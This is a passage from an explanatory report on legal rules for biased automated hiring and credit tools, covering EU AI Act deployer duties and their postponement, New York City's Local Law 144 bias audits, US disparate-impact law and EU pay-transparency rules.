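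The Act places other duties on deployers, the organisations that use a system. Under Article 26 they must follow the provider's instructions, assign competent people to oversee the system, monitor how it works, and tell workers and applicants that they are using it. They are responsible for the suitability of input data only where they control those data. Article 27 requires some deployers to assess a system's effects on fundamental rights before they use it. It covers public bodies, private providers of public services, and firms that assess credit or price life and health insurance. A welfare office like Amsterdam's would have to make this assessment, but an ordinary private call centre would not.

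None of these duties for high-risk systems applies yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the Act on 8 July 2026 and postponed them. The amendment took effect on 27 July, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026). According to the updated timeline in European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), the duties will apply from 2 December 2027 to uses such as hiring and credit, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products. They were delayed partly because the European standards bodies had missed two deadlines for the technical standards that providers are supposed to follow. By October 2026 those bodies had published one standard, on quality management.

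The amendment also addresses bias that clean training data may not prevent. Its preamble states that harmful biases can result from what deployers do, so the AI Act's *Article 4a* allows deployers to process sensitive information, such as ethnic origin, where they strictly need it to find and correct bias. The article particularly mentions systems whose outputs affect their later inputs, as when police records reflect where officers patrolled because of earlier predictions.

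But the article only gives permission, and it "does not create any obligation to conduct such bias detection and correction" for deployers. The call centre could use data on ethnic origin only if synthetic or anonymised data would not do, and it would have to delete them once it had corrected the bias. It could not pass them to anyone else, so if it found a gap in a system it had bought, it would have to report the problem to the vendor without sharing the records that revealed it.

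Older European discrimination law can cover more of a firm's procedures. It prohibits indirect discrimination, in which an apparently neutral rule puts a protected group at a particular disadvantage and the employer cannot justify the rule. A seven o'clock start copied from another town could count as indirect discrimination, even though no training record is false. Someone would first have to notice the disadvantage and bring a case.

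### New York City's audit law

New York City's Local Law 144, enforced since July 2023, requires employers to measure the outcomes of automated tools that help them decide on hiring or promotion. They must have an independent auditor examine each tool every year, publish the impact ratios and notify candidates. The ratios cover sex, race and combinations of the two, so an audit could reveal the gap for B women that separate comparisons by sex and race would miss. The law sets no minimum ratio and does not require an employer to correct a low one.

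The city's method can also understate the disparity at a strict cut-off. For a tool that produces scores, the auditor compares the share of each group that scores above the median of everyone tested. In the earlier example, where the groups are equal in size and group B's average score is half a standard deviation below A's, about 60% of A and 40% of B score above the median, a ratio of 0.67. If the employer interviews only people who score at least one standard deviation above A's average, the actual ratio is 0.42. The published ratio would still be 0.67, because the audit uses the median rather than the employer's cut-off.

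Compliance with New York City's Local Law 144 has been hard to establish. In *Null Compliance* (2024), by Lucas Wright and colleagues, 155 student investigators checked 391 employers and found 18 audit reports and 13 notices. The other employers had not necessarily broken the law, because it covers only tools that weigh heavily in a decision, and employers judge for themselves whether theirs do. Outsiders therefore can't distinguish an exempt employer from one that ignores the rules.

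The New York State Comptroller examined the city's enforcement in an audit published in December 2025. The responsible department had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, while the Comptroller's auditors found at least 17 possible cases among the same companies. The department had received only two complaints in two years, which is unsurprising because applicants seldom know how an employer scored them.

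### Disparate impact in the United States

In American law, the doctrine of disparate impact is a more direct way to challenge a procedure. Under this doctrine, an employment practice that disproportionately excludes a protected group can be illegal even if nobody intended to discriminate. The employer can defend the practice by showing it is related to the job and necessary for the business. The Supreme Court established the doctrine in *Griggs v. Duke Power* in 1971, and Congress wrote it into the Civil Rights Act in 1991. The doctrine can apply to a target, a cut-off or a referral rule as well as to a model trained on false labels.

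Accurate data can still help an employer defend itself. The call centre could point out that referred workers do stay longer. A challenger could then propose an alternative that serves the business as well and excludes fewer people, such as pairing every newcomer with an experienced colleague. A court would have to decide whether the alternative was good enough.

Federal enforcement weakened sharply in 2025. An executive order in April directed agencies to give disparate-impact cases the lowest priority, and the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, which handles workplace discrimination complaints, moved to close its pending disparate-impact charges by the end of September. The order did not repeal the statute, so applicants could still sue. In May, a federal judge allowed an age discrimination claim over Workday's screening software to proceed on behalf of other applicants as well.

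In January 2025 another order had revoked the 1965 order that required federal contractors to take affirmative action. Dobbin and colleagues found that job tests did little harm under the outside monitoring that the 1965 order set up. If monitoring was the reason, employers who now add automated tests will lack one of the few conditions known to have made testing safer.

### Which rules reach data and which reach procedures

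| Rule | Does it reach training data? | Does it reach the procedure? |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 10 | Yes, from December 2027 | In part, through design choices and assumptions |
| AI Act, Article 26 | No, though it covers some input data | Yes, through oversight and monitoring, from December 2027 |
| AI Act, Article 4a | It permits checks for bias | It permits them but does not require deployers to make them |
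| Local Law 144 | No | It requires published ratios but no correction |
| European rules on indirect discrimination | Only through their effects | Yes, if someone brings a case |
| US disparate-impact law | Only through its effects | Yes, though federal agencies have largely withdrawn |

The EU's Pay Transparency Directive, which member states had to put into national law by June 2026, bars employers from asking applicants what they earned before. It also entitles workers to know the average pay of women and men who do the same work. The EU's directive on platform work, with a deadline of 2 December 2026, requires platforms to explain the automated systems that affect their workers and to review the effects at least every two years.

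These rules matter for exploitation because they reveal pay differences that personalised offers conceal. At the call centre, B workers cannot organise to refuse the $60 offers until they learn that others get $80. The Pay Transparency Directive would entitle them to that information if A and B were men and women, but if A and B were two ethnic groups, it would give them only the averages for women and men, which could be identical.
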